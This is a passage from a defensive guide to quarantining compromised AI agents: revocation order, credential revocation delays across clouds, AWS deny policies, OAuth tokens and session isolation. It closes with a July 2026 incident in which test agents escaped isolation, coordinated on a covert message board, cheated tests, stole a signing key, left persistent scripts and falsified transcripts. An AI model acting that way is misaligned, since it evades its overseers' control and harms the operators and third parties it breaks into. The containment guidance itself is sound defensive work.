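A reasonable middle course for this type of malware is to disconnect the infected machine, then immediately revoke the token from another one. Without a connection, the monitoring service cannot detect that GitHub has refused the token. The infected machine must then stay offline until someone has removed the service, or the first check after reconnection will trigger the deletion. Marinho's slower order is safer when the responder cannot confirm the isolation or does not know which other machines hold the token.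 Agents often share credentials, so the malware may be monitoring the same token on several machines, and the responder would need to isolate all of them before revoking it.

The defender may not control when a token is revoked. GitHub automatically revokes valid tokens that someone pushes to a public repository. GitHub (2026) also lets anyone submit an exposed token for revocation, without proving ownership. In May, the malware's last-resort method of sending out data could put the victim's token in a public commit message, along with a warning that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. A stranger who reported the token to be helpful could start the deletion while the victim was still preparing. This is a good reason to isolate a suspect machine immediately, even if the defender intends to revoke the token later.

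### When isolation may trigger the deletion

Marinho considers isolation safe against the August worm. The service acts only on an error code from GitHub, and a disconnected machine receives no code. The Miasma code uses the same kind of check, as did the May malware according to Snyk and Unit 42, so isolation should be safe against both.

The safest automatic rule for isolating the machine is to drop all its traffic silently and never return a block page. If the firewall drops the traffic, the malware gets no answer. Some company web filters instead intercept encrypted traffic and return their own "forbidden" page, often with error code 403. A script that checks only the code could treat that page as GitHub's refusal of a revoked token.

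An earlier version of the worm, from November 2025, was more dangerous to isolate. It destroyed data when it lost access to both GitHub, where it sent stolen secrets, and npm, through which it spread (GitLab, 2025). On Windows, it tried to delete all the user's files and overwrite the freed disk space. On Linux and macOS, it overwrote files before deleting them, which made recovery nearly impossible.

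The malware's published code checks for working GitHub access, then searches GitHub for a token stolen from another victim, then looks for an npm token on the machine. If all three checks fail, it starts deleting data. A disconnected machine would fail the first two, so the code suggests that cutting the network could trigger the deletion if the machine has no npm token. GitLab warned about GitHub or npm cutting off the malware's access but did not test isolating a machine. An unexpected network error might instead crash the program before it deletes anything.

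Advice from the time does not resolve the problem. Fox, of the software company Sonatype, warns in Assured (2025) that the malware may wipe a system when it detects containment, and recommends isolating the system, taking a forensic image and analysing the copy. If loss of connection is the trigger, isolating the system could cause the wipe. Brezinski and Killalea had warned in 2002 that disconnecting a machine might set off a "deadman switch" that wipes evidence.

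Pausing the whole machine from outside avoids both problems, because paused malware cannot check a token or delete a file. The defender can then copy the memory and disk, cut the network and revoke the credentials while the machine is paused. Pausing only the agent's process would not be enough, because the monitoring service in the May malware ran separately and would have continued after the agent stopped.

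### Choosing an order

No published test compares these orders on live agents, so the choices below are based on the timing estimates and on how the known malware works.

| Situation | Order |
|---|---|
| The defender can pause the agent's whole machine | Pause, cut network, revoke, copy, notify dependent workflows |
| The defender can cut the network but not pause the machine | Drop all traffic, revoke, copy memory and then disk |
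| Several machines hold the same token | Pause or isolate all of them, then revoke |
| Known malware destroys data when it goes offline, and pausing is impossible | Disable the malware, cut network, revoke, copy |
| An intruder is already deleting or downloading data | Revoke the cloud account in use at once, and isolate the machine in parallel |
| A supplier runs the agent and offers no way to pause or isolate it | Revoke, then request the supplier's records |

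The order in the first row suits most agents that run on a company's own cloud machines and is a sensible automatic default. The software should wait up to a few seconds for confirmation of the pause before revoking anything. If no confirmation comes, it should cut the network and continue. AWS's order is still reasonable where pausing is impossible, the agent's permissions are narrow and the evidence matters more than ending access a minute or two sooner.

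When an intruder is already destroying data through a cloud account, waiting for a snapshot makes little sense. The malware versions from May, June and August checked a GitHub token, so disabling the agent's AWS role would not have triggered them. The response can disable the AWS role immediately and revoke the GitHub token after it has paused or isolated the machine. A future version could check an AWS credential instead. The defender would then have to weigh the risk of triggering the malware against the data the intruder was deleting.

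## What does revoking a credential stop, and what does it leave working?

Revoking the canary doesn't reduce the agent's access, because the canary never gave any useful access, and it prevents further alerts if someone tries the canary again. The response has to revoke the agent's real credentials. An agent usually holds several, such as a role in a cloud account, a key for the model provider, a GitHub token and tokens for a user's email, and revoking one leaves the others working. The software can revoke most of them in parallel, but it must wait until the machine is paused or isolated before revoking a GitHub token that malware may be monitoring.

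Saul (2025), who heads AWS's customer incident response team, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in responders' inventories. Saul recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory in which every such identity has a human owner and a tested revocation procedure.

The main types differ in what survives revocation and for how long:

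| Credential | How the defender revokes it | What can go on working | Time until services refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Deactivate the key and deny its user every action | Temporary sessions made with the key, if the user is not denied | About 4 seconds in tests |
| Google API key | Delete the key | The key itself, on servers that the deletion has not reached | 8 to 23 minutes in tests; about 1 minute for newer Gemini keys |
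| AWS role credentials | Attach a deny policy to the role | Credentials issued after the policy's cut-off | About 4 seconds in tests; AWS allows for minutes |
| Access token | Send a revocation request to the issuer | The refresh token, which can fetch a replacement | Immediate at the issuer, later elsewhere |
| Refresh token | Send a revocation request to the issuer | Access tokens already issued, unless the issuer cancels them too | Renewal stops once the issuer acts |
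| Self-contained signed token | No direct way, unless services check with the issuer or receive notices from it | The token itself | Up to its remaining lifetime |

### Long-lived keys

Leaked long-lived keys often stay active because nobody disables them. The security company Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs that had leaked in public, and 9,308 (88%) still worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026).

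When AWS learns that a customer's key has leaked, it sometimes attaches a quarantine policy to the user account that owns the key. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Known compromised IAM user access key*, the policy blocks commonly abused actions, such as starting new servers, but an attacker can still use the key for many other dangerous actions the account permits. A defender who finds this policy on an account should still revoke the key.

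Temporary credentials obtained with an AWS key also keep working after the key is deactivated. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes investigations in which intruders had obtained such credentials and their sessions outlasted the key. These sessions last 12 hours by default and up to 36, and an intruder whose session has enough rights can reactivate the key.

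The remedy is to deny the user account every action. AWS checks the user's permissions on each request, so the denial also stops existing sessions. CrowdStrike prefers this to deleting the user account or removing its policies, because investigators can still see what the intruder was able to do and staff can easily restore the user's access. Denying every action this way does not work for the root user, which has full access to the AWS account. Only a policy set above the AWS account can contain the root user's sessions, although these last an hour at most.

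Red Canary, another security company, warns of the opposite mistake, in which responders revoke one temporary credential after another without finding the long-lived key that produces them. The intruder may also have a second long-lived key in reserve. Software that finds a suspicious temporary credential should therefore look up the user or role it came from and deny access there.

Google API keys took much longer to stop working. In May 2026, Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reported ten trials in which the security company Aikido created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests per second until none succeeded. The keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. The success rate also fell unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

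If the agent held a Google API key with the median delay, the 41-second response in the earlier comparison would take more than 16 minutes. Leon found no way to speed up the deletion and advises responders to allow 30 minutes for it, watching the key's usage in Google's console meanwhile. The console groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, which makes this harder. Newer Gemini keys stopped working sooner, after about a minute, and service-account keys, which programs use to log in, after about five seconds. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May as a top-priority bug.

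Revocation can also be delayed when the defender runs the service that accepts the key. Many services check keys at a gateway, a server that sits in front of them, and gateways often store recent results to save time. *Managing API Keys for AI Agents* (Davies, 2026) describes one commercial gateway that stores the result for a valid key for 60 seconds by default, so a revoked key keeps working there until the entry expires. A shorter setting makes revocation faster but requires more lookups.

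### Revoking an AWS role's sessions

A defender cannot delete temporary role credentials, but can make them useless by denying the role all permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that the role's permissions are evaluated every time someone uses the credentials. The denial therefore stops all the role's sessions, including any clean ones that staff start later to replace the agent.

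A deny policy with a condition on issue time avoids that side effect. An administrator can create one with a button in the AWS console, and software can attach the same policy itself. Suppose the response runs at 14:00:00 on 1 December 2026. The policy would be:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "DenySessionsIssuedBeforeCutoff",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
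    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T14:00:30Z"}
    }
  }
}
```

On each request, AWS compares the credentials' issue time with the cut-off in the last condition. If the issue time is earlier, the policy denies every action on every resource.

| Credentials issued at | Result |
|---|---|
| 13:20:00 | Denied once the policy takes effect |
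| 14:00:12 | Denied, although AWS issued them after the response ran |
| 14:00:45 | Unaffected |

The cut-off is set 30 seconds ahead because the policy needs time to spread. Without that margin, an agent that renewed its credentials at 14:00:12, before the policy had reached its region, would have kept its access. AWS uses about the same margin when an administrator presses the button described in *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. Pressing the button again moves the cut-off to the new time.

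The response software needs permission to change the role's policies. It cannot use this method on service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. Roles created by AWS's staff sign-in service need a separate procedure. The policy also doesn't affect long-lived keys, because requests signed with them don't include an issue time.

The policy also stops every other session of the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. On Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for agents, one role covers all of an agent's operations, and AWS says customers can't narrow it for a single run in the service's settings. However, the agent can request a narrower role for each task, which lets the defender cut off that role instead of the broader one.

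### Blocking renewal

If the agent can still obtain new credentials after its access is revoked, it can regain access at any time. How the defender prevents this depends on where the agent gets the credentials.

An agent on an Amazon virtual server gets its role credentials from a metadata service on that server. Mogull (2023), in *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, found that this service keeps supplying revoked credentials until they expire, because nothing notifies it of the revocation. The software on the server also keeps credentials in memory. The Python library Mogull tested checked for new ones only 15 minutes before the old ones expired, which by default tends to happen about every six hours.

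Mogull was worried about legitimate applications that stay broken for hours, but the same behaviour creates a worse problem for a defender containing an agent. All the agent's requests fail during the verification step. Hours later, the metadata service fetches credentials issued after the cut-off, and the agent regains access. To prevent this, the software should both detach the role from the server and revoke the existing credentials. Detaching the role alone leaves the credentials already on the server working.

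If a thief has copied an agent's credentials but the agent has done nothing wrong, it may not be necessary to cut off the agent. Mogull locked out a thief while keeping a test application running by changing the role's policy so that AWS accepted the role's credentials only from the defender's private network. This fails if the thief also controls a machine inside that network.

Agents that run elsewhere usually request a role from AWS directly. The defender can block renewal by editing the role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role, or by disabling the login the agent uses to make the request.

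Agents on developers' laptops often use the developer's login. Disabling that login at the company's identity provider, the central system that handles staff logins, does not end sessions that AWS has already started. AWS gives the example of an employee who starts a 12-hour session at 8 a.m. and loses the company login at 9 a.m. but can still use AWS until 8 p.m.

AWS's *Revoke user access* sets out an order for cutting off such a person completely:

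1. Add the user to a deny policy that covers the whole organisation.
2. Remove the user's permission to take on roles, including permission through groups.
3. Disable the user at the company's identity provider, if there is one.
4. Delete the user's active sign-in sessions.
5. Disable the user in AWS's staff sign-in service.
6. Keep the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours, until every old role session has expired.

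Step 2 is necessary because a disabled user with an open sign-in session can continue to take on new roles. The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. If an administrator disables the user first, they can't delete the session in the console without re-enabling the user. A script that runs all the steps at once could also disable the user before deleting the session.

### Targeting one session

A defender who knows which session triggered the canary can block that session and leave the others working. AWS identifies each session by the role's identifier followed by a session name, which the program requesting the role chooses. A deny policy can match that combination with the `aws:userid` condition. If the launch software uses the run number as the session name and also puts it in the canary's record, the response can fill in the condition automatically from the alert.

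This method can fail when a session uses its role to take on a second role, because it can then choose a new name that the policy doesn't match. AWS therefore recommends also setting a source identity, an optional label that nobody can change once the session has begun and that carries over to later roles. The trust policy can require this label. A rule that denies access based on the source identity has no cut-off time, so it also blocks renewed credentials with the same label.

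If nobody set a source identity before the incident, the defender can instead apply the issue-time policy to every role the agent might have reached. This interrupts more sessions but doesn't depend on names.

Some resources, such as storage buckets, also have their own policies that grant access. If a defender only removes permissions from a role, the agent may still be able to use a bucket whose policy grants it access. An explicit deny on the role overrides that grant, which is a good reason to deny actions rather than just remove permissions. AWS advises adding a deny to the resource as well.

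### How soon a permission change takes effect

AWS says that a program can read a new policy back immediately, but the systems that approve requests may take "several seconds or longer" to apply it. Reading the policy back therefore doesn't prove that AWS is enforcing it yet. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay to copying between servers and regions and to caches that hold old answers, and tells customers to verify that a change has spread before relying on it.

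Researchers have measured much shorter delays than the providers warn of. Agavriloae, in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, puts the AWS delay at about four seconds. The blogger Kabinet reproduced the AWS result in February 2026 and also tested three other clouds, in *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*.

| Provider | Change tested | Measured delay | Provider's own figure |
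|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Deny policy attached to a user | About 4 seconds | Several seconds to a few minutes |
| Google Cloud | Service account disabled | About 5 seconds | About 2 minutes or longer for policy changes |
| Microsoft Entra | User disabled | 9 to 14 seconds | Up to 15 minutes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Deny policy attached to a user | About 7 seconds | None given |

The measurements come from a few runs on small test accounts, so the providers' figures are safer for planning. If the delay were four seconds rather than the 30 assumed earlier, the fastest response would take 15 seconds instead of 41. The method of revocation can matter more than the provider. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that group membership changes can take from several minutes to hours to take effect, and that removing someone from a group tends to take longer than adding them. Removing an agent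 from a privileged group is therefore a poor way to contain it.

Delays can also grow without warning. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reproduces AWS status notices about a December 2023 fault that slowed permission changes while existing credentials worked normally. A new deny policy could have taken effect late that day, leaving the thief's access intact until then. A response that pauses the session and cuts its network is less exposed to such a fault, because neither step depends on AWS spreading a permission change.

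### An intruder with administrator rights

A four-second delay is harmless with most agents, but it is a serious problem if the intruder can change permissions and so undo a containment measure before it takes effect.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* tested this from the responder's position. A test program held administrator rights in an AWS account and tried to keep them, while the responder tried nearly a dozen ways of removing them. The program survived almost everything done inside the account:

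| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny policies, including the issue-time policy | Undone |
| Limits on the identity's maximum permissions | Undone |
| Adding the user to a denied group | Undone |
| Deactivating the access key | Access survived |
| Deleting the role | Access survived |
| AWS's automated containment procedure | Undone |
| Deny policy set for the organisation | Held |

A service control policy was the measure that worked. Companies often group their AWS accounts into an organisation, and a service control policy limits what anyone in the member accounts can do. An administrator of a member account cannot remove the policy, because it is managed from outside that account. Agavriloae, who wrote the test program, recommends applying such a policy before disabling keys and sessions in the usual way. AWS has closed one of the gaps he reported, so a deleted key can no longer create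 a new key, but the others remained at the time of writing.

Sonrai Security sells a product that relies on service control policies, so it has an interest in this result. But CrowdStrike also recommended these policies in 2023 for sessions that survive revocation, and they work because the intruder has no permission to edit them. Scripts that rapidly repeated a measure until it stayed in place also beat the test program on some attempts, but Sonrai regards them as a last resort because they exploit the timing of one particular program.

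AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists what these policies do not restrict:

- users and roles in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation;
- service-linked roles;
- identities from accounts outside the organisation, even if a resource's own policy lets them in;
- a few tasks of the root user and some related Amazon services, such as Mechanical Turk.

They are also unavailable to a company with a single standalone account. An agent should never run in the management account, because the strongest form of containment doesn't apply there. If one does, the defender has to attach an ordinary deny policy to it, which may fail if the agent can edit permissions.

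AWS strongly recommends testing a service control policy before attaching it to a whole organisation, because an error can lock people out of important services. A defender can write a policy in advance that names a single test identity, check that it blocks only that identity, and have the response software replace the test identity's name with the agent's during an incident.

Most agents don't need to manage permissions. If an agent's role cannot change policies, create users or pass on roles, a policy inside the account is much more likely to stay in effect. Removing those rights beforehand takes less work than building a response that can stop an agent with administrator rights.

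### Access tokens, refresh tokens and the grant

Many services outside the big cloud providers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. The user's approval creates a grant, under which the issuer gives the program an access token and usually a refresh token. Revoking only the access token accomplishes little, because the agent can use the refresh token to get a new one. The response should revoke the refresh token or, where the issuer allows it, the whole grant.

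The standard way to revoke a token is to send a request to its issuer, as defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013), also known as RFC 7009. The issuer revokes the token named in the request and, depending on its policy, the related tokens and the grant. If the request names a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens "should" revoke the related ones too, but this is not an absolute requirement, so software should send a request for each token it knows of. Lodderstedt describes revocation as immediate but accepts that some servers may receive notice of it later, and sets no maximum delay.

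A login server can report success without revoking a token. According to its documentation, AuthHero, a login server that follows RFC 7009, gives the same reply when it revokes a token, when the token does not exist and when the token belongs to a different program. This keeps strangers from using the replies to find out which tokens are real. But if security software logs in under its own name and asks the server to revoke an agent's token, it gets a success reply and the token keeps working. The software has to use the agent's own client credentials or a separate administrative function, and then test whether the service refuses the token.

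*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2024) proposes a way for a security tool to tell an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026 (IETF, 2026), so responders cannot count on it being available. It would also disconnect the user's other programs along with the agent.

Emergency revocation can also leave other credentials working. The software-building service Buildkite lets an administrator revoke an organisation's OAuth access in one step, including remote MCP connections. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists personal API tokens, browser sessions, tokens for its build machines and OAuth tokens without a refresh token as still valid afterwards. The revocation runs in the background and doesn't affect later approvals, so an agent with access to a user's open browser session might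 approve itself again.

### Tokens that services check for themselves

Some access tokens are self-contained. The token lists what its holder may do and when it expires, and carries the issuer's digital signature. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which saves time on every request, but the service can then accept a token after the issuer has revoked it. If an agent holds a one-hour access token with 40 minutes left, revoking its refresh token prevents renewal, but the agent can still use the access token for those 40 minutes.

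One remedy is token introspection, a standard query that lets the service check with the issuer whether a token is still active. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) accepts the extra network request in its design, arguing that the ability to revoke at short notice usually justifies it. Its alternative is tokens that expire after about five minutes, which need frequent renewal but limit the damage without any revocation message. If the service caches the issuer's answers, a revoked token can keep working until the cached answer expires, as it can with the gateway that has a 60-second cache.

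The issuer can also replace its signing key. Once services stop trusting the old key, they reject every token signed with it, including those of innocent users. This is drastic for one misbehaving agent, but necessary if a thief has the signing key and can forge tokens.

Delegation makes revocation harder. An agent may give a helper agent a narrower version of its own token, in some designs without contacting the issuer, and the helper can pass on a still narrower one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because nothing immediately notifies the services at the end of the chain that the user has cut off the first agent. It suggests limiting how many operations a token permits. With a limit of 20, for instance, an agent can perform only 20 operations with a token, however fast it works, even if the revocation never reaches those services.

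### Revocation notices

An issuer can notify services that a credential has been revoked instead of waiting for them to check. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed security messages between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific messages, such as a notice that a session has been revoked. Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation in Entra, its identity service, to cut off tokens before they expire. Kabinet's delays of 9 to 14 seconds come from tests with this feature switched on. After one of those tests, Entra kept blocking the user for a while even though the account was active again, so restoring an agent's access can also take time.

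A notice can arrive and still change nothing. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer queues a signed message.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that could accept the credential starts refusing it and confirms this.
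6. No forbidden action takes effect during a fixed observation period.

An experiment on 16 Amazon servers tested the gap between stages 4 and 5. Eight gateways controlled an agent's access to files and a database, and two receivers passed revocation messages to four gateways each. In the faulty condition, a network rule stopped one receiver from reaching its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every message, so the issuer saw a successful delivery. Its four gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. When delivery worked normally, no call got through.

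The design sent half the calls to the cut-off gateways, so the result was necessarily identical in all 30 rounds and in a second run on fresh servers. The 112 calls do not measure how often such faults occur, but they show that an issuer can record a revocation as successful while half the gateways still accept the revoked agent.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, on ten file and database tasks. They revoked its session after its first tool call. When delivery worked, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. With the fault, the agent made 344 more calls, which changed files or database records 145 times. In a separate audit of eight cases, a rule that declared revocation complete at stage 4 was wrong in seven, and a rule that waited for stage 5 was wrong in five. A gateway may confirm the revocation only after a forbidden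 call has gone through, so a defender also has to check the files and databases.

The response software's verification step should therefore send a test request through every gateway the agent could have used, because a refusal from one gateway shows only that that gateway has changed. The software also needs a complete list of gateways, since the experiment's method cannot detect an action through an unregistered gateway.

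### Requests already in progress

Revocation applies to future requests. If an agent has already ordered a payment or scheduled a deletion, the service may carry it out without checking the credential again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates three situations: revocation can stop an agent from reading more data, but it does not cancel a request a service has accepted, and it cannot recall data the agent has already sent. Revocation also stops the agent from retrying a request whose outcome is unknown, so the defender has to find out whether the original went through.

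*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The defender then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. Every ordinary check passes, but another program can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. In the paper's tests, a previously scheduled action still took effect after two cancellations, and after one attempt to retire the agent's authority at the issuer alone. The action failed when the service that would carry it out had its own block.

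The response software therefore needs to be able to list and cancel the agent's pending work at each service, as well as revoke its credentials. If a service offers no such list, Zhu and Wang would record the outcome as indeterminate, even after a long wait without activity. They also warn against deleting every helper program that the agent has used, because one helper may be working for two agents with separate permissions. The defender should stop only the helper's work for the suspect agent.

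## How is an agent's session quarantined?

An agent works in a loop. A controlling program requests an action from the model, has a tool carry it out, adds the result to the context and requests the next action. Quarantine has to stop this loop, prevent it from restarting, and end anything the session has already started elsewhere.

Killing the controlling program may stop the agent for only a few seconds, because many hosting platforms automatically restart a program that exits and give it the same identity and access. If the program saved its context to disk, the new copy may also resume where the old one stopped, with any hostile instructions still in its context. So the defender also has to switch off automatic restarts and revoke the agent's credentials.

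An agent whose credentials are revoked is still running and can look for others. OpenAI found this tendency in models involved in a July 2026 incident, described below, in which agents under test escaped from an isolated environment. During training, the models had increasingly learned to probe the systems around them, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Revoked credentials would look like the same kind of fault. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, so other agents may give up sooner, but a defender can't count on that.

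### What the defender has to isolate

| Part of the session | What can continue if the defender overlooks it | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent's loop and any commands it has started | Pause the machine or container and block restarts |
| Network | Uploads, downloads and remote control | Drop all traffic and end open connections |
| Tool connections | Work that a tool server does with its own credentials | Cancel the session's requests at each tool server |
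| Queued actions | Scheduled jobs, messages and payments | Hold or cancel them at the service that will carry them out |
| Sub-agents | Helper agents working on the same task | Pause every agent that the session started |
| Shared storage | Other agents' use of files the session wrote | Copy the files, then block access to them |
| Long-term memory | Hostile instructions that later sessions load | Freeze it and give later sessions an earlier version |

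A new firewall rule may not close connections that are already open, because some firewalls check only the start of each connection. The response software should also end those connections and confirm that no traffic is leaving the machine.

Tool connections are easy to miss because the agent may not hold the credentials they use. Suppose an agent asks an MCP server on another machine to export a year of invoices, and that server has its own token for the accounting system. Pausing the agent and revoking its credentials won't stop the export. If the server records which session made each request, the response software can cancel the quarantined session's work without affecting other sessions.

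The software that launches sub-agents should likewise record which session started each one, so that the automated response can find them all, including any started by other sub-agents. The response should pause the original agent first, since that agent could otherwise start more sub-agents while the response works through the list. A second check of the list will catch any that started in the meantime.

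An agent's long-term memory consists of notes it saves in one session and loads in later ones. If a hostile web page led the agent to save a false instruction, later sessions can repeat the misbehaviour even on a new machine with new credentials. The defender should keep a copy of the memory for investigators and restore a version from before the hostile text arrived. The text may have arrived well before the session that used the canary, so each saved version needs a date and a session number.

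Files in shared storage can spread the same problem faster, because other agents may read them within seconds. If the logs record which files the suspect session wrote or changed, the defender can block only those, so that harmless work elsewhere in the store can continue.

### Pausing, cutting the network and killing

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves working | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
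| Pause | Every program in the paused machine or container | Copied credentials, queued actions and agents elsewhere | Memory and files as they were at that moment |
| Cut the network | Online access, and new model output if the model runs elsewhere | Commands already running on the machine | Memory and files, though running programs can change them |
| Kill | The killed programs, unless the platform restarts them | Copied credentials, queued actions and agents elsewhere | Files, if the platform keeps the disk, but not memory |

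On Linux, software can pause a container with the freezer, an operating-system feature that stops the container's processes from getting processor time. An intruder who controls the operating system beneath the container could lift the pause, so in that case the defender should pause the whole virtual machine from the server that hosts it. A long pause may make the session impossible to resume, because other services close idle connections and temporary credentials expire, but investigators rarely need to resume it.

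Cutting the network affects an agent more than it affects ordinary malware, because most agents use a model on another company's servers and can't get their next action without a connection. An agent whose model is on the same machine can keep running offline.

Killing the session works on almost any platform, including those with no pause function, but it destroys any evidence held only in memory. It is a reasonable choice when the agent is doing damage and the defender can't pause it, or when complete logs exist elsewhere.

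A copy of the memory also contains the agent's real credentials. The defender should restrict access to the copy and revoke every credential in it. Investigators also need records that the agent could not edit, such as the model provider's request logs, the tool servers' logs and network records. They can compare these with the agent's transcript, which may be incomplete or false.

### Circuit breakers for dependent workflows

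Quarantining an agent can leave other programs waiting for it. Suppose a customer-service workflow relies on an agent to check each refund. If the agent stops responding, the workflow may retry endlessly or fail halfway through a payment. It may also start a replacement under the same agent identity, which would undo the quarantine.

A circuit breaker is software that sits between the workflow and the agent to prevent this. Normally it passes requests through. After a set number of failures, it opens and immediately rejects further requests so that the workflow can switch to a fallback. After a waiting period, an ordinary circuit breaker sends a test request and closes again if the request succeeds.

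In a quarantine, the circuit breaker should open as soon as the notice arrives, without waiting for failures, and stay open until staff close it. Otherwise, an automatic test request could put a restarted agent back to work before anyone had examined it.

AWS suggests building the fallback into Step Functions, its service for running multi-step workflows. A step catches the error from an unavailable agent and sends the work down a safe path. This also covers the time before the quarantine notice arrives, since AWS's sequence sends that notice last. The fallback should not be another agent with the same memory and inputs, because it may go wrong in the same way. In the refund example, the workflow could put requests in a queue for staff.

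### Restoring the agent

AWS recommends more than one approver to prevent premature reactivation. If one approval were enough, an employee might release the agent too early under pressure from colleagues whose work has stopped, and an intruder could release it with one stolen administrator account. The response software should therefore have permission to quarantine an agent but not to release it, and the release procedure should require approvals from different accounts.

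AWS recommends that responders quarantine and restore agents manually using runbooks, which are scripted procedures that leave an audit trail. The automatic response can use the same runbook pattern, so staff don't have to learn a separate procedure for emergencies.

Approvers need to know what caused the hit and whether the cause is gone. They should also check that the agent has new credentials, a clean memory and no queued actions. Starting a new session on a rebuilt machine is safer than resuming the paused one, which would bring back the context that may have caused the hit. Staff could first give the agent read-only access and a new canary, then restore its other permissions once it has worked normally for a while.

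### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat the test. They communicated through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages.

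| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI to unusual agent activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access to Artifactory, takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, with a rebuilt Artifactory server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
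| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Agents steal a signing key from OpenAI's Artifactory server; Hugging Face cuts off their access to its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents use the stolen key material again; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |

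*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first containment to 4 July, based on a conference talk by the company. According to OpenAI's later technical report, Artifactory failed late that day and responders revoked the credentials on 5 July.

That first containment followed much of the usual advice. Responders preserved the server's storage, blocked the flaw the agents had used and stopped giving new sessions a shared login. But the agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. On 9 July, the server issued year-long access tokens without requiring a login, so removing the shared login had not kept the agents out.

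OpenAI closed one route and then put the same research model back to work beside a server with other flaws. It had also trained that model while an earlier message board was in use, and the training reinforced unauthorised communication between agents. Quarantining individual sessions could not remove what the model had learned, and OpenAI withdrew the whole model family. It reported that all the family's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, but later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

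The number of agents also made quarantine harder. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. Stopping one session would have left the others working. The other sessions would not have appeared in a list of sub-agents, because OpenAI had launched them as separate, isolated sessions. To find them, investigators would have needed the logs of the server that all the agents used. Some agents also left scripts that sent information to the message board after their sessions had ended.

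Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The findings are hard to reconcile, but both are reasons for investigators to keep records outside an agent's reach.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the software failed to raise the alert's criticality and call in the on-call team. The agents were active over a weekend, and in less than 13 hours they went from running code in one container to having administrator access across several groups of servers. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered the production systems on 11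 July and lost access on 13 July, after about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. The effect of the cut-off itself is difficult to judge. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped significantly by the morning of 12 July, as many sessions ended and the agents found little that helped them cheat, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July.

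Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the evidence outside the company.

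In the OpenAI incident, agents could use the stolen signing key to forge access tokens that Artifactory accepted, so revoking existing tokens would not have stopped them. After the theft, key material and code for forging tokens remained in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. Six days later, agents running a different model found them and created an administrator token, without needing any program still running from the earlier attack. OpenAI could have prevented this by replacing the key and isolating the storage, but it appears to have learned of the theft only during the investigation that followed.

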